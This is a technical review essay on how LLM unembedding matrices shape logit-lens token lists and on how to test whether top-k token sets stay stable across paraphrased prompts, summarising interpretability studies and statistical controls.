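A logit also depends on the length of the token's row. If the state is (2, 1), a token with row (1, 0.5) gets a logit of 2.5, while a token with the much longer row (3, 0) gets 6, even though only the first row points in exactly the same direction as the state. If the state is (−2, 1), the second token's logit drops to −6, below the first token's −1.5. A longer row makes a token's logits more extreme in both directions, so it keeps the token near the top across prompts only if most states point at least partly the same way as the row.

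Row length is a bigger problem for methods whose scores can't be negative. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) list tokens for each attention head of the smallest GPT-2 without using a prompt. A head's weights define a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional state space. Yamagiwa et al. project each row of W_U onto that subspace and rank tokens by the length of the projection, so a long row always has an advantage. Before projecting, they subtract the average row from every row and scale each result to length 1, because they found that this lowered the scores of less interpretable tokens.

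The average row has no effect on an ordinary readout. In the toy example with the rows (1, 0) for "Paris", (0.8, 0.5) for "Rome" and (0.9, 0.9) for "the", adding (5, 5) to every row raises all three logits by 15 for the state (2, 1), and by 5 for the state (2, −1). The ranking and the probabilities stay the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The offset does affect comparisons between rows. In the smallest GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, the rows share an offset so large that almost any two look nearly parallel.

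An offset shared by hidden states does change the ranking. Adding (0, 3) to both states in the toy example adds nothing to the logit of "Paris", 1.5 to that of "Rome" and 2.7 to that of "the". "The" then ranks first for both states, whereas "Paris" ranked first for the second state before. The final normalization scales this contribution differently across prompts, but it favors the same tokens each time. Unlike the bias b, this offset can exist in any model and can differ from layer to layer.

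In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect by averaging the logit lens's probabilities over many texts, doing the same for the model's final output, and calculating the divergence between the two averages. A lens that was wrong about individual texts but favoured no particular tokens overall would score near zero. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B was only 0.0068 bits.

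"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" suggests that the logit lens is biased partly because the updates from later layers don't average out to zero. By leaving out those updates, the logit lens also leaves out a constant that the model normally relies on. The paper's first correction adds a learned constant for each layer before decoding. The full tuned lens also learns a matrix, and its bias was much lower than the logit lens's.

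### Undertrained tokens and extreme dimensions

Every vocabulary contains some tokens that the model hardly saw in training, such as reserved slots, fragments of spam and scraps of code. They enter the vocabulary because developers often build it from different text than they train the model on. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* looks for these tokens with a score that sums the absolute values of the coordinates of a token's row in the unembedding matrix, along a particular set of perpendicular directions. This score approximates the row's length, so rows with low scores are mostly short.

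The study flagged tokens that scored more than two standard deviations below the average. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.9 percent of the vocabulary. The lowest-scoring included empty reserved entries, Chinese lottery spam and a token already known to make the model misbehave. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring were mostly single characters and control characters. The study did not check its candidates against existing labelled lists of such tokens, so its error rate is unknown.

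A token with a short row in the unembedding matrix usually stays out of a readout, because its logit stays close to zero while others rise well above it. But if a state points away from most rows, most logits are negative, and a logit near zero can be the highest. In principle, a strange token could therefore top an early layer's list simply because the other tokens scored poorly.

Extreme values in the hidden state have a better-documented effect. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They looked for dimensions (single coordinates of the state) whose typical size was in the top 1 percent of all values. Each model had 4 to 38 such dimensions out of several thousand.

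Macocco and colleagues found 36 dimensions in Pythia-12B that favour common tokens. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Removing 36 random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When they kept only the 36, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, and "the" came first on 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. For the tokens these dimensions favour most, they contributed about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 dimensions together. The other dimensions have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context.

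Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-14B behaved similarly, but removing the extreme dimensions from OPT-13B and Gemma-9B hardly changed their accuracy. In OPT, the contributions to the favoured token's logit almost cancelled out. StableLM-12B lost accuracy when its extreme dimensions were removed, but they had no clear link to common words. An extreme value in the state is therefore a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't prove that there is any.

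Most of the extreme dimensions in the last layer are not extreme in earlier layers, so these results don't carry over directly to intermediate readouts. But Macocco and colleagues trace part of these dimensions' size to large weights and biases in the final normalization. The logit lens applies that normalization at every layer, so it may inflate the same dimensions in layers where they would otherwise be ordinary.

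### Finding the matrix's main directions

The simplest way to read the matrix without a prompt is to pick a direction and list the rows closest to it. This mostly finds spelling variants. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the difference between the rows of "bug" and "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG" are at the top of the list, while "debug" and "glitch" are lower down, with about half the similarity. Nielsen and colleagues add that nearest-neighbour searches among rows generally suffer from "hubs", a few rows that are neighbours of very many others for purely geometric reasons.

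Singular value decomposition instead finds the directions in which the whole matrix varies most. It starts with the direction in hidden-state space along which a step of length 1 moves the logits furthest, counting all tokens equally. That is the first singular direction, and the distance the logits move is its singular value. The next direction is the one that moves the logits furthest among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as the state has coordinates. In symbols,

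W_U = U S Vᵀ

where the columns of V are the directions, S contains the singular values in descending order, and each column of U has one number per token. A step of length 1 along direction i changes token t's logit by S_i × U_ti. Sorting column i of U gives the token list for that direction.

A vocabulary of four tokens shows how this works. The singular values are 6 and 2.

| Token | Row of W_U | Number in U for direction 1 | Number in U for direction 2 |
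|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | (3, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| red | (−3, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| blue | (−3, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first direction separates animals from colours, and the second separates "cat" from "dog" and "red" from "blue". The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because negating a column of U and the matching column of V leaves the matrix unchanged. "Cat" and "dog" could equally be at the bottom of the first list, so a full reading has to include both ends.

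*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applied this to three models and listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 largest directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the largest direction gave punctuation and common words such as "in", "and" and "the". Other directions gave words in all capitals such as "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "REQUIRED", plural nouns such as "pizzas", "cups" and "cafes", and numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest direction gave old spellings of English words, such as "myfelf" and "houfe", where the f stands for the long s of early printing. Another gave French plural adjectives. Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B gave Korean characters, and the author withheld other lists from that model as unfit to publish.

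The study also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Gemma's lists didn't change, while some of Qwen's changed from brackets to words from several languages. But the withheld vocabulary was present before and after the training.

The lists clearly have some structure, but the study also treats them as a record of each model's training data. For example, it concludes from the old spellings that Gemma's data contained a large volume of digitized historical documents. The old spellings may instead form a tight cluster because they are rare tokens. At each step, training lowers the logits of all the tokens that didn't come next, which pushes the rows of rare tokens in much the same direction. Many of the other groups share a form, such as capital letters or a plural ending, at least as clearly as they share a meaning.

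The study lists only one end of each direction, although which end counts as the top is arbitrary. It doesn't subtract the average row before computing the directions, so a large offset shared by all rows could produce a large first singular value without affecting any prediction. This could partly explain why the first singular value is 3.8 times the second in Gemma and 5.9 times in Qwen. The study also doesn't compare its directions with random ones, as Geva and colleagues did.

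### What the smallest directions decide

The 30 largest directions are about 1 percent of the 2,880 in GPT-OSS-120B. They move the logits most, but they don't necessarily change which token comes first. In the four-token example, the state (1, 0.1) gives "cat" 3.1 and "dog" 2.9. Reducing the first coordinate by 0.2 changes every logit by 0.6, but "cat" stays first. The same reduction in the second coordinate changes every logit by only 0.2, yet it puts "dog" first.

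Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu first removed the average row and included the normalization's weights in the matrix. He then compared two ways of measuring a change in the logits, writing δ_t for the change in token t's logit:

logit distance = Σ δ_t²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ p_t (δ_t − δ̄)²

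The logit distance counts every token equally. The prediction change weights each token by its probability p_t and measures how much the change in its logit differs from the probability-weighted average change δ̄. Almost all tokens are improbable in any given context, so the two measures can differ greatly.

Xu sorted the directions by singular value into twenty equal bands. For each of 1,024 texts, he replaced the part of the final hidden state lying in the bottom band with its average over other texts, and compared this with random changes of the same length. The bottom-band change moved the logits less than the random changes did, but changed the prediction several times as much on average. It changed the top token in 25 to 48 percent of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 percent for random changes. The tenth of texts with the largest effect accounted for most of the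 extra prediction error, and the typical text showed almost none.

This is probably because the two leading candidates for the next word often differ along these directions. The bottom band contains 5 percent of the directions but several times that share of the squared difference between the two candidates' rows. Xu also copied the bottom-band part of the state from one text into another, choosing a source text whose top token was the other text's second choice. That token then came first in 48 to 66 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 40 percent for random replacements.

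The largest directions still matter, since removing the top band increased the prediction error at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models. But a study that lists only the largest directions describes the broad groups in the vocabulary and omits directions that often determine which of the likely words the model predicts. Listing the top tokens of the smallest directions might not solve this, because those lists rank the whole vocabulary, while the smallest directions matter for how they separate a few likely words. Xu tested only the final hidden state, so it isn't known whether the small directions are as important in readouts of earlier layers.

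### Splitting rows into shared features

Singular directions must be perpendicular, and there can be no more of them than the state has coordinates. Sparse Readout Prism, which He and colleagues developed partly to compare lenses fitted on different texts, has neither restriction. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each row from a few of them:

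w_t = μ + Σ z_ti d_i + r_t

Here μ is the average row, d_i is a learned direction called a feature, z_ti is how much of that feature the token's row contains, and r_t is the part of the row that the dictionary does not reconstruct. For Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and each row uses at most 256. Taking the dot product of each part with the decoded state splits the token's logit into contributions from the features and a remainder. When two tokens are compared, μ cancels out.

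For example, after the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", "bug" scored 20.37 logits above "insect". Features contributed 20.43 logits to this difference, and the remainder contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features whose top tokens concern software defects. The unembedding row for "bug" is the same in every context, but a text about insects produces a state that aligns with different features in that row.

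The dictionary depends on text data as well as the weights. He and colleagues collected final states on English text, sampled the tokens predicted from those states more often in training, and penalized errors in the top token's logit. Once trained, the dictionary is the same for all prompts and layers.

They tested the dictionary on 8,009 logit differences in six models and compared it with six simpler ways of rebuilding the unembedding matrix's rows. A difference counted as reconstructed if the dictionary gave the right token the higher logit and the error was less than half the true difference. In a separate test, they replaced the whole matrix with the rebuilt one and checked whether the model's top token stayed the same.

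| Model | Differences reconstructed | Best simpler method | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4% | 66.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0% | 62.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 63.9% | 90.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7% | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1% | 62.4% | 75.4% |

The advantage over simpler methods is clear in every model, but two other results limit what the features can explain. The dictionary reconstructed 97 percent of the differences in the group with the widest gaps between tokens but only 23 percent in the group with the narrowest, and narrow gaps often determine which tokens make a top-k list. In Gemma-4-E2B, the rebuilt matrix captured 83 percent of the variation in the rows but kept the top token in only 33 percent of cases. As with Xu's smallest directions, a small error in the rows can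 have a large effect on the prediction.

The explanations are also longer than the "bug" example suggests. In the six models, 65 to 107 features were typically needed to reach 80 percent of the total contributions to a score. Still, eight features for each meaning of an ambiguous word were enough for He and colleagues to identify the intended meaning in new sentences with about 90 percent accuracy on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41 percent when they shuffled the training labels.

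Features could be products of one training run, so the researchers trained three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B from different random seeds, at each of two sizes. For each pair of tokens, such as "bug" and "insect", they listed the top tokens of the features in each dictionary that favoured each side. Of the tokens that two dictionaries' lists shared, 72 to 75 percent were also in the third's list, compared with 43 to 49 percent for a nearest-neighbour method and less than 2 percent for unrelated pairs.

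That figure covers only tokens shared by the groups from two runs. The Jaccard overlap between the full groups averaged 0.21 to 0.24. If two groups contain 100 tokens each, an overlap of 0.21 means that they share about 35. Individual features were also unstable, because the tokens of one feature were often spread over several features in another run. The broad subject of a group is therefore fairly reproducible, but individual features and their exact token lists are not.

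### Decoding features learned from hidden states

Researchers train sparse autoencoders more often on hidden states than on the rows of W_U. The resulting features are active on only some inputs. Vocabulary projection describes such a feature by applying the logit lens to its direction, as if that direction were a hidden state.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave each feature's 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to another language model, which wrote a short description of the feature. They compared this method with the usual one, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most.

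Researchers used two tests to evaluate descriptions of features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model tried to pick the text that matched the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

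Vocabulary projection was better at describing effects than causes. Its descriptions of features from Gemma-2-2B's hidden states passed the output test 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for descriptions based on activating texts. For neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its descriptions passed the input test 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 85.6 percent for those based on activating texts. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best. For example, one feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense only as the idea of a trade war or a bidding war.

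These scores are well above chance but far from reliable for any single feature. The output test is also fairly easy, because a description only needs to fit the feature better than it fits two random ones. But vocabulary projection is a single matrix multiplication, so it takes little compute to get a first guess about millions of features.

### Why these lists never change

A token list computed from weights alone has a Jaccard overlap of 1 between any two prompts, because the calculation doesn't use a prompt. Gemma's list of old spellings is the same whether the model is processing a sermon or a Python script, and a feature's projected tokens are the same even on texts where the feature is inactive. This invariance therefore isn't evidence about what any layer is doing. To connect the list to a layer's activity, a researcher has to measure something that can vary with the prompt, such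 as how far the state extends along a singular direction or how active a feature is.

Ordinary readouts have the same problem to the extent that fixed terms and shared offsets determine them. In the example with "Paris" and "cheese", the two lists were identical, and everything specific to the prompts was just below the cut-off. A recurring list that differs between models isn't better evidence, because models with different weights can have different fixed terms and offsets.

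## How is the stability of a top-k set tested?

A researcher can test whether a top-k set reflects a prompt's subject by rewording the prompt and seeing which tokens remain. The researcher also has to measure how much the sets overlap for prompts on different subjects, because fixed terms, shared offsets and common words can put the same tokens in every set.

### Running the test

A basic version of the test has six steps:

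1. Fix the model, the lens, the layer, the token position and k.
2. Choose a number of subjects and write several prompts about each, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to the city of".
3. Run the model on every prompt, decode the hidden state at the chosen layer and position, and keep the k highest-scoring tokens.
4. Measure the overlap for every pair of prompts about the same subject, and average the results.
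5. Do the same for pairs of prompts about different subjects. This is the mismatched-prompt control.
6. Subtract the second average from the first.

The two averages are comparable only if the wording varies about equally in both kinds of pair. If all the paraphrases end in "the city of" and the unrelated prompts end in a colon, the paraphrases may agree more just because the same kind of word comes next. To control for this, a researcher can put every subject into the same set of templates, then compare pairs that share a subject but not a template with pairs that share neither. Pairs that share only a template show how much agreement the wording produces by itself.

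The right control prompts depend on the claim being tested. Prompts about other landmarks probably share some city names with the Eiffel Tower prompts, so subtracting their overlap leaves mainly what is particular to Paris. Subtracting the overlap with cooking recipes would also leave what relates to cities in general.

### Measuring overlap

Two sets of size k that share s tokens contain 2k − s distinct tokens between them, so their Jaccard overlap (shared tokens divided by distinct tokens) is

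J = s / (2k − s)

Solving for s gives the shared count behind a reported overlap:

s = 2kJ / (1 + J)

With k = 20, an overlap J of 0.5 means about 13 shared tokens, while sharing 10 of the 20 gives a J of 0.33. Converting J to a number of shared tokens is exact for one pair of sets but approximate for an average over pairs. If one pair shares all 20 tokens and another shares none, the average J is 0.5, which converts to 13.3 tokens, although the pairs share 10 on average.

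Jaccard overlap ignores order. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced for lists such as search results, gives more weight to the top. It uses the agreement A_d, the fraction of the first d items that two lists have in common, at every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

The researcher chooses p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p concentrates the weight near the top. The lists "Paris, France, Rome" and "France, Paris, London" have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5, and their agreement is 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and 2/3 at depth three. Moving "Paris" to the top of the second list leaves the Jaccard overlap unchanged but raises the agreement at depth one to 1, which adds 0.1 to the score when p = 0.9. At this p, the first 20 depths carry only 88 percent of the total weight, so a score computed from 20 tokens involves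 some assumption about the tokens below them.

Ties can also distort the score. Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.27 and 20.30 both round to 20.25, so the software has to break the tie. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that ordering tied search results by document ID inflates similarity, because tied documents then appear in the same order in both lists. Ordering tied tokens by their number in the vocabulary should have the same effect, and it can also determine which of them make the top k.

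A researcher who already has a particular token in mind can use a hit rate instead. The hit rate at k is the share of prompts on which that token is in the top k. The researcher then subtracts the hit rate of a control token of the same type. If "Paris" is in the top 20 on 70 percent of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" is on 50 percent, the hit rate for "Paris" is only 20 percentage points above the control. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, use this measure to look for places and universities that a prompt implies but never names. They look up the first token of each main word in a name and take the best rank. A two-word name therefore has two chances to score a hit, so its control should ideally have two main words as well.

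### Why random sets are too weak a baseline

Two sets of k tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens share k²/V tokens on average, because each token in the first set has a k/V chance of being in the second. For k = 20 and V = 50,000, that is 0.008 tokens, or about one shared token per 125 pairs of sets, so almost any real overlap looks large by comparison.

Some measures correct for this kind of chance. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes Kuncheva's index as one of the two most widely accepted measures for top-k lists, along with Jaccard:

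(sV − k²) / (k(V − k))

The index is 0 when two sets share as many items as random sets would, and 1 when they are identical. If two sets share 13 of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the index is 0.6499, and the plain fraction 13/20 is 0.65. The correction for chance is negligible here because random sets of this size rarely share a token.

Top-k sets from unrelated prompts overlap far more than random sets would, because models rank common words highly. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which presents a method for recognizing related models, compared one model's top 20 tokens on one prompt with another model's on a different prompt. Near the last layer, the Jaccard overlap averaged 0.089 for pairs of models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for other pairs. Random sets of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would average 0.0002.

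A control also helps explain overlaps that persist. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, gave a model a blend of two possible next tokens as input, weighted 60 to 40. They compared the logit lens's top ten tokens for the blend with the top five from runs on each token alone. The overlap with the weaker token's run fell in later layers but never reached zero. They explain that the two single-token runs had some top tokens in common. Measuring the overlap between those two runs would show how much of the remainder to expect even if the blended run kept no trace of the weaker token.

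The mismatched-prompt control measures this background directly. If the top-k sets did not depend on the subject, those from prompts about the same subject would on average overlap no more than those from prompts about different subjects, provided the wording varied equally. Any difference between the two averages beyond sampling error therefore comes from something that prompts about the same subject share.

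### Two invented cases

In both of the following cases, k is 20 and paraphrases share 14 tokens.

| | Shared by paraphrases | Shared by unrelated prompts | Difference in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 14 (J = 0.54) | 3 (J = 0.08) | 0.46 |
| Case B | 14 (J = 0.54) | 13 (J = 0.48) | 0.06 |

A study that reported only the paraphrases would score both cases the same. In case A, changing the subject removes most of the agreement, so most of the shared tokens depend on something in the prompts. In case B, the sets are almost as similar when the subject changes. About 13 of the 14 shared tokens could be common words or tokens that the decoder ranks highly everywhere, and an average difference of one token is weak evidence of content.

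Case B doesn't show that the layer lacks information about the subject. The differences could be just below the cutoff, as they were for "Paris" and "cheese" in the example with large fixed terms. To check, a researcher could subtract each token's average logit over many unrelated prompts and rank the tokens again. If the paraphrases then agreed much more than the unrelated prompts did, the common tokens had been keeping the differences out of the top-k set.

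Case A could also be explained more simply by the words the paraphrases share. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower contains "Eiffel" and "Tower", and a readout may contain tokens that usually occur near those words, whatever the prompt asks. Prompts such as "The engineer behind the Eiffel Tower was named" can test this because they keep the name and change the question. If "Paris" and "France" remain in the set, they are tied to the mention of the tower and aren't specific to the question about its location.

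An overlap of 0.54 may also be closer to the practical maximum than it looks, because the sets can differ even when the prompts are identical. For TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues decoded one model at two levels of numerical precision, using separate code, and the sets overlapped by 0.98. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits lowered the overlap with the 16-bit version to 0.92. Storing them in 4 bits lowered it to 0.82–0.85, a change of about two of the 20 tokens.

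In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline to test a different kind of top-k list, the connections inside a model that matter most when it grades text. The baseline was the overlap between lists computed from two halves of the same data. When they reworded the grading instructions, the new lists overlapped the originals by about that much. Only renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably. A researcher who averages token scores over many prompts could use the same split-half comparison to measure how much disagreement comes from the choice of prompts alone.

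### Why tokens change places at the cutoff

Some tokens leave a top-k set because the hidden state changed a lot, and others because they were barely in it. Suppose token a is ranked 20th and token b 21st. Their score margin m is the difference between their logits. If z is the vector that W_U multiplies, then

m = (w_a − w_b) · z

where w_a and w_b are the tokens' rows in W_U. Shifting z by a vector v changes the margin by (w_a − w_b) · v. The tokens change places once this change is negative and larger in size than m. The shift that achieves this most efficiently points directly along w_b − w_a, and the tokens tie when its length is

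m / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where the double bars mean length. *Selective sampling for accelerating training of deep neural networks* (2019) derives this formula for the two highest scores of a classifier, and the algebra is the same for any two tokens.

In the toy vocabulary from the beginning, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 0.1 for the state (2, 1). Their rows, (0.8, 0.5) and (1, 0), are 0.54 apart. The smallest shift in the state that makes them tie is 0.1 / 0.54, or about 0.19, which is 8 percent of the state's length. Making "Paris" tie with "the", which scores 2.7, takes a shift of at least 0.77.

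A random shift usually has to be much longer, because only the part along w_a − w_b affects the margin. If the state has 4,096 coordinates, that part is typically about 1/64 of the shift's length. But paraphrases don't shift the state at random, and many tokens are usually near the cutoff, any of which could cross it.

Small changes in rank near the cutoff can lower the overlap considerably. If the top 17 tokens stay the same and the tokens ranked 18th to 20th change places with those ranked 21st to 23rd, J falls from 1 to 0.74. A researcher can detect this by checking how the missing tokens rank under the other prompt. If most of one prompt's top 20 are in the other prompt's top 40, the set has changed mainly because tokens near the cutoff swapped places. If the missing tokens have fallen thousands of places, the readout has changed much more. Reporting the margin between ranks k and k +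 1 also shows how easily the set could change.

### The Token Constraint Bound

Margins describe one pair of tokens at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, instead estimate how far the final hidden state can move before the whole probability distribution changes by a chosen amount. The paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *How Stable is the Next Token?*. They call the measure the Token Constraint Bound:

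TCB = ε / √( Σ p_t² ‖w_t − w̄‖² )

Here p_t is token t's probability, w_t is its row in W_U, and w̄ is the average row, weighted by probability. The researcher sets ε, the largest acceptable distance between the old and new probabilities. The square root measures how much the probabilities change when the state changes slightly. It is large when tokens with high probability have rows far from the average. To a first approximation, any shift shorter than the bound keeps the change in probabilities within ε.

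This doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same. Suppose N tokens are equally likely and each row is at distance 1 from the average row. The sum is then 1/N and the bound is ε√N, which is ten times larger for 400 tokens than for four because each token has less probability to gain or lose. But the tokens are tied in both cases, so the slightest shift can reorder them.

The same problem appears in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability and at −0.40 with the margin between the top two. A high bound on these prompts therefore mostly meant that the probability was spread over many tokens. On 360 prompts designed to produce confident predictions, the first correlation fell to 0.08 and the second rose to 0.62. The bound is a reasonable indicator of a secure top token when the model's prediction is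 confident, but a poor one for comparing mixed prompts.

Liu and colleagues also used the bound to choose prompts. When they selected prompts for both accuracy and a high bound, worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 65 percent, compared with 40 percent when they selected for the probability of the right answer and 25 percent for the original prompts. A stable prediction can still be wrong. On one school maths problem, adding the clarification "7 days" raised the bound from 8.2 to 47 but lowered accuracy from 100 percent to zero.

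These experiments cover the final layer, and Liu and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work. The formula could be applied to a logit-lens readout, but the probabilities would be the lens's, not the model's. The margins at the cutoff are more directly relevant to the stability of a top-k set.

### Choices that change the result

The overlap J is more sensitive to a single changed token when k is small. Replacing one token lowers J from 1 to 0.67 when k is 5, but only to 0.98 when k is 100. However, a larger k also lets in more tokens with little connection to the prompt. Wu and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise, although their method separated related from unrelated models about equally well for values from 10 to 100. Hit rates can depend much more on k. For one model, Ni and Zou's hit rate minus control was 0.12 at k = 10, 0.85 at k = 100 and 0.70 at k = 500. Reporting results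 for several values of k avoids relying on one cutoff.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same token. Most vocabularies have separate entries for "Paris" with and without a space before it. These count as different tokens if researchers compare token IDs, but as the same token if they compare decoded text with the spaces removed. Merging entries can leave fewer than k items in a set, in which case the formula for the shared count no longer applies. Both methods also count a fragment such as "co" as a match even when it begins different words.

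Synonyms and translations don't match under either method. If one paraphrase gives "car" and another gives "automobile" or the French "voiture", J counts them as entirely different tokens. Statisticians have a similar problem when they compare sets of variables that contain near-duplicates. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures that give credit for similar items, using all 16,384 pairs of sets that can be drawn from seven variables. These measures gave very different results from one that gives no such credit. One measure also behaved badly at high stability, when several items in one set matched a single item in the other. For token sets, "bug", "bugs" and "BUG" in one set shouldn't count as three matches for a single "bug" in the other. The researcher should fix the matching rule in advance and must apply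 it to the unrelated prompts too, since a generous rule also raises their overlap.

The choice of token position can make the test meaningless. In a left-to-right language model, a hidden state depends only on the text up to its position. If two prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", their states at "Tower" are identical whatever follows, so the overlap is always 1. At the last token, the states depend on the whole prompt, but they also reflect what kind of word should come next, which can differ between prompts. Ending all prompts with the same few words reduces this difference.

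Pairs of prompts aren't independent observations. Ten paraphrases of one prompt produce 45 pairs, and a single odd paraphrase affects nine of them. A study with 20 subjects has 900 such pairs but only 20 subjects to generalize from, so error estimates should come from resampling whole subjects. When Ni and Zou resampled the 18 places behind one of their results instead of its 54 individual records, the 95 percent interval widened from 0.78–0.92 to 0.67–0.92. A shuffling test can also account for this dependence. Wu and colleagues shuffled family labels among whole models and recalculated the gap each time. A study of prompts could similarly shuffle subject labels among whole prompts within each template.

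A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one will tend to overstate the difference. A model with 64 layers gives 64 chances of a lucky result, and trying four values of k raises that to 256, although neighbouring layers are not independent. Choosing the layers on one group of subjects and running the test on another avoids this problem. Ni and Zou recorded their choices before collecting each model's test data. Even so, two rules for selecting layers gave very different results for Qwen3.6-27B, with a hit rate minus control of 0.22 averaged over layers 52 to 55 and 0.73 at layer 62. Readers therefore also need the results for every layer to see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

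## Which token sets stay the same when the prompt changes?

The most direct evidence would be the overlap between paraphrases' top-k sets at every layer of a model, with unrelated prompts as the control. None of the closest studies reports this overlap layer by layer. Some follow one or two tokens as the prompt changes. Others decode an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts, which produces a single list, so there is no overlap to calculate. Together, the studies cover a wide range of prompt changes, from a swapped name to entirely unrelated text.

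### Small changes of wording

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, altered 677 school maths problems without changing the correct answers. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and reformatted the numbers in the other 336, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They gave both versions to three instruction-tuned models and applied the logit lens at the position of the answer. For each pair, they recorded the first layer at which the top tokens differed. They counted a pair as flipped if the model solved the original problem but not the altered one.

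| Model | Layers | Pairs that flipped | First different top token, flipped pairs | First different top token, other pairs | Chance that a flipped pair differs earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 45.1% | layer 9.1 | layer 11.6 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 33.5% | layer 13.0 | layer 14.7 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28.8% | layer 17.2 | layer 19.5 | 0.61 |

The last column compares a randomly chosen flipped pair with a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 would mean the layer carries no information. Flipped pairs diverged earlier in all three models, but only by about two layers on average. The top token also changed well before the last layer in unflipped pairs. An early change in the top token is therefore a weak sign that the answer will change.

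The layers before the first difference don't necessarily hold stable content either. The decoder can favour the same token on every prompt, so even two unrelated maths problems might share a top token in those layers. Only a comparison between unrelated problems could distinguish this bias from stable content. The measure also stops at the first difference, so it can't show whether the top tokens matched again later. Han and colleagues' formula for the lens leaves out the final normalization, which can change a ranking.

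They also measured the divergence between the full lens distributions. In Mistral, the average divergence of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. Some of this growth follows from the definition of a flip, because a model that gives two different answers must have different predictions at the last layer. The gap at layer 4 is more informative because the model had not yet produced an answer at that point.

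The layer where the top tokens first differ may not be where the error arises. Han and colleagues took 60 flipped pairs per model and copied hidden states from the original run into the reworded run, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer for 43 pairs in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. All three models had a clear first layer of divergence, but copying the hidden state at a single layer usually fixed the answer only in Llama.

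### Rewordings chosen to cause errors

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to reword factual questions so that another model would answer them wrongly, while keeping the meaning the same. A third model judged whether the meaning had survived. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on reworded versions of questions it had originally answered correctly. On one standard question set, a single rewording caused an error 40 percent of the time, and at least one of five rewordings did so 87 percent of the time.

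They then used a version of the logit lens to compare two tokens at each layer, the first token of the right answer and the first token of the wrong answer that the reworded question produced:

log p(right) − log p(wrong)

The softmax's total cancels out, so this is the score margin between the two tokens.

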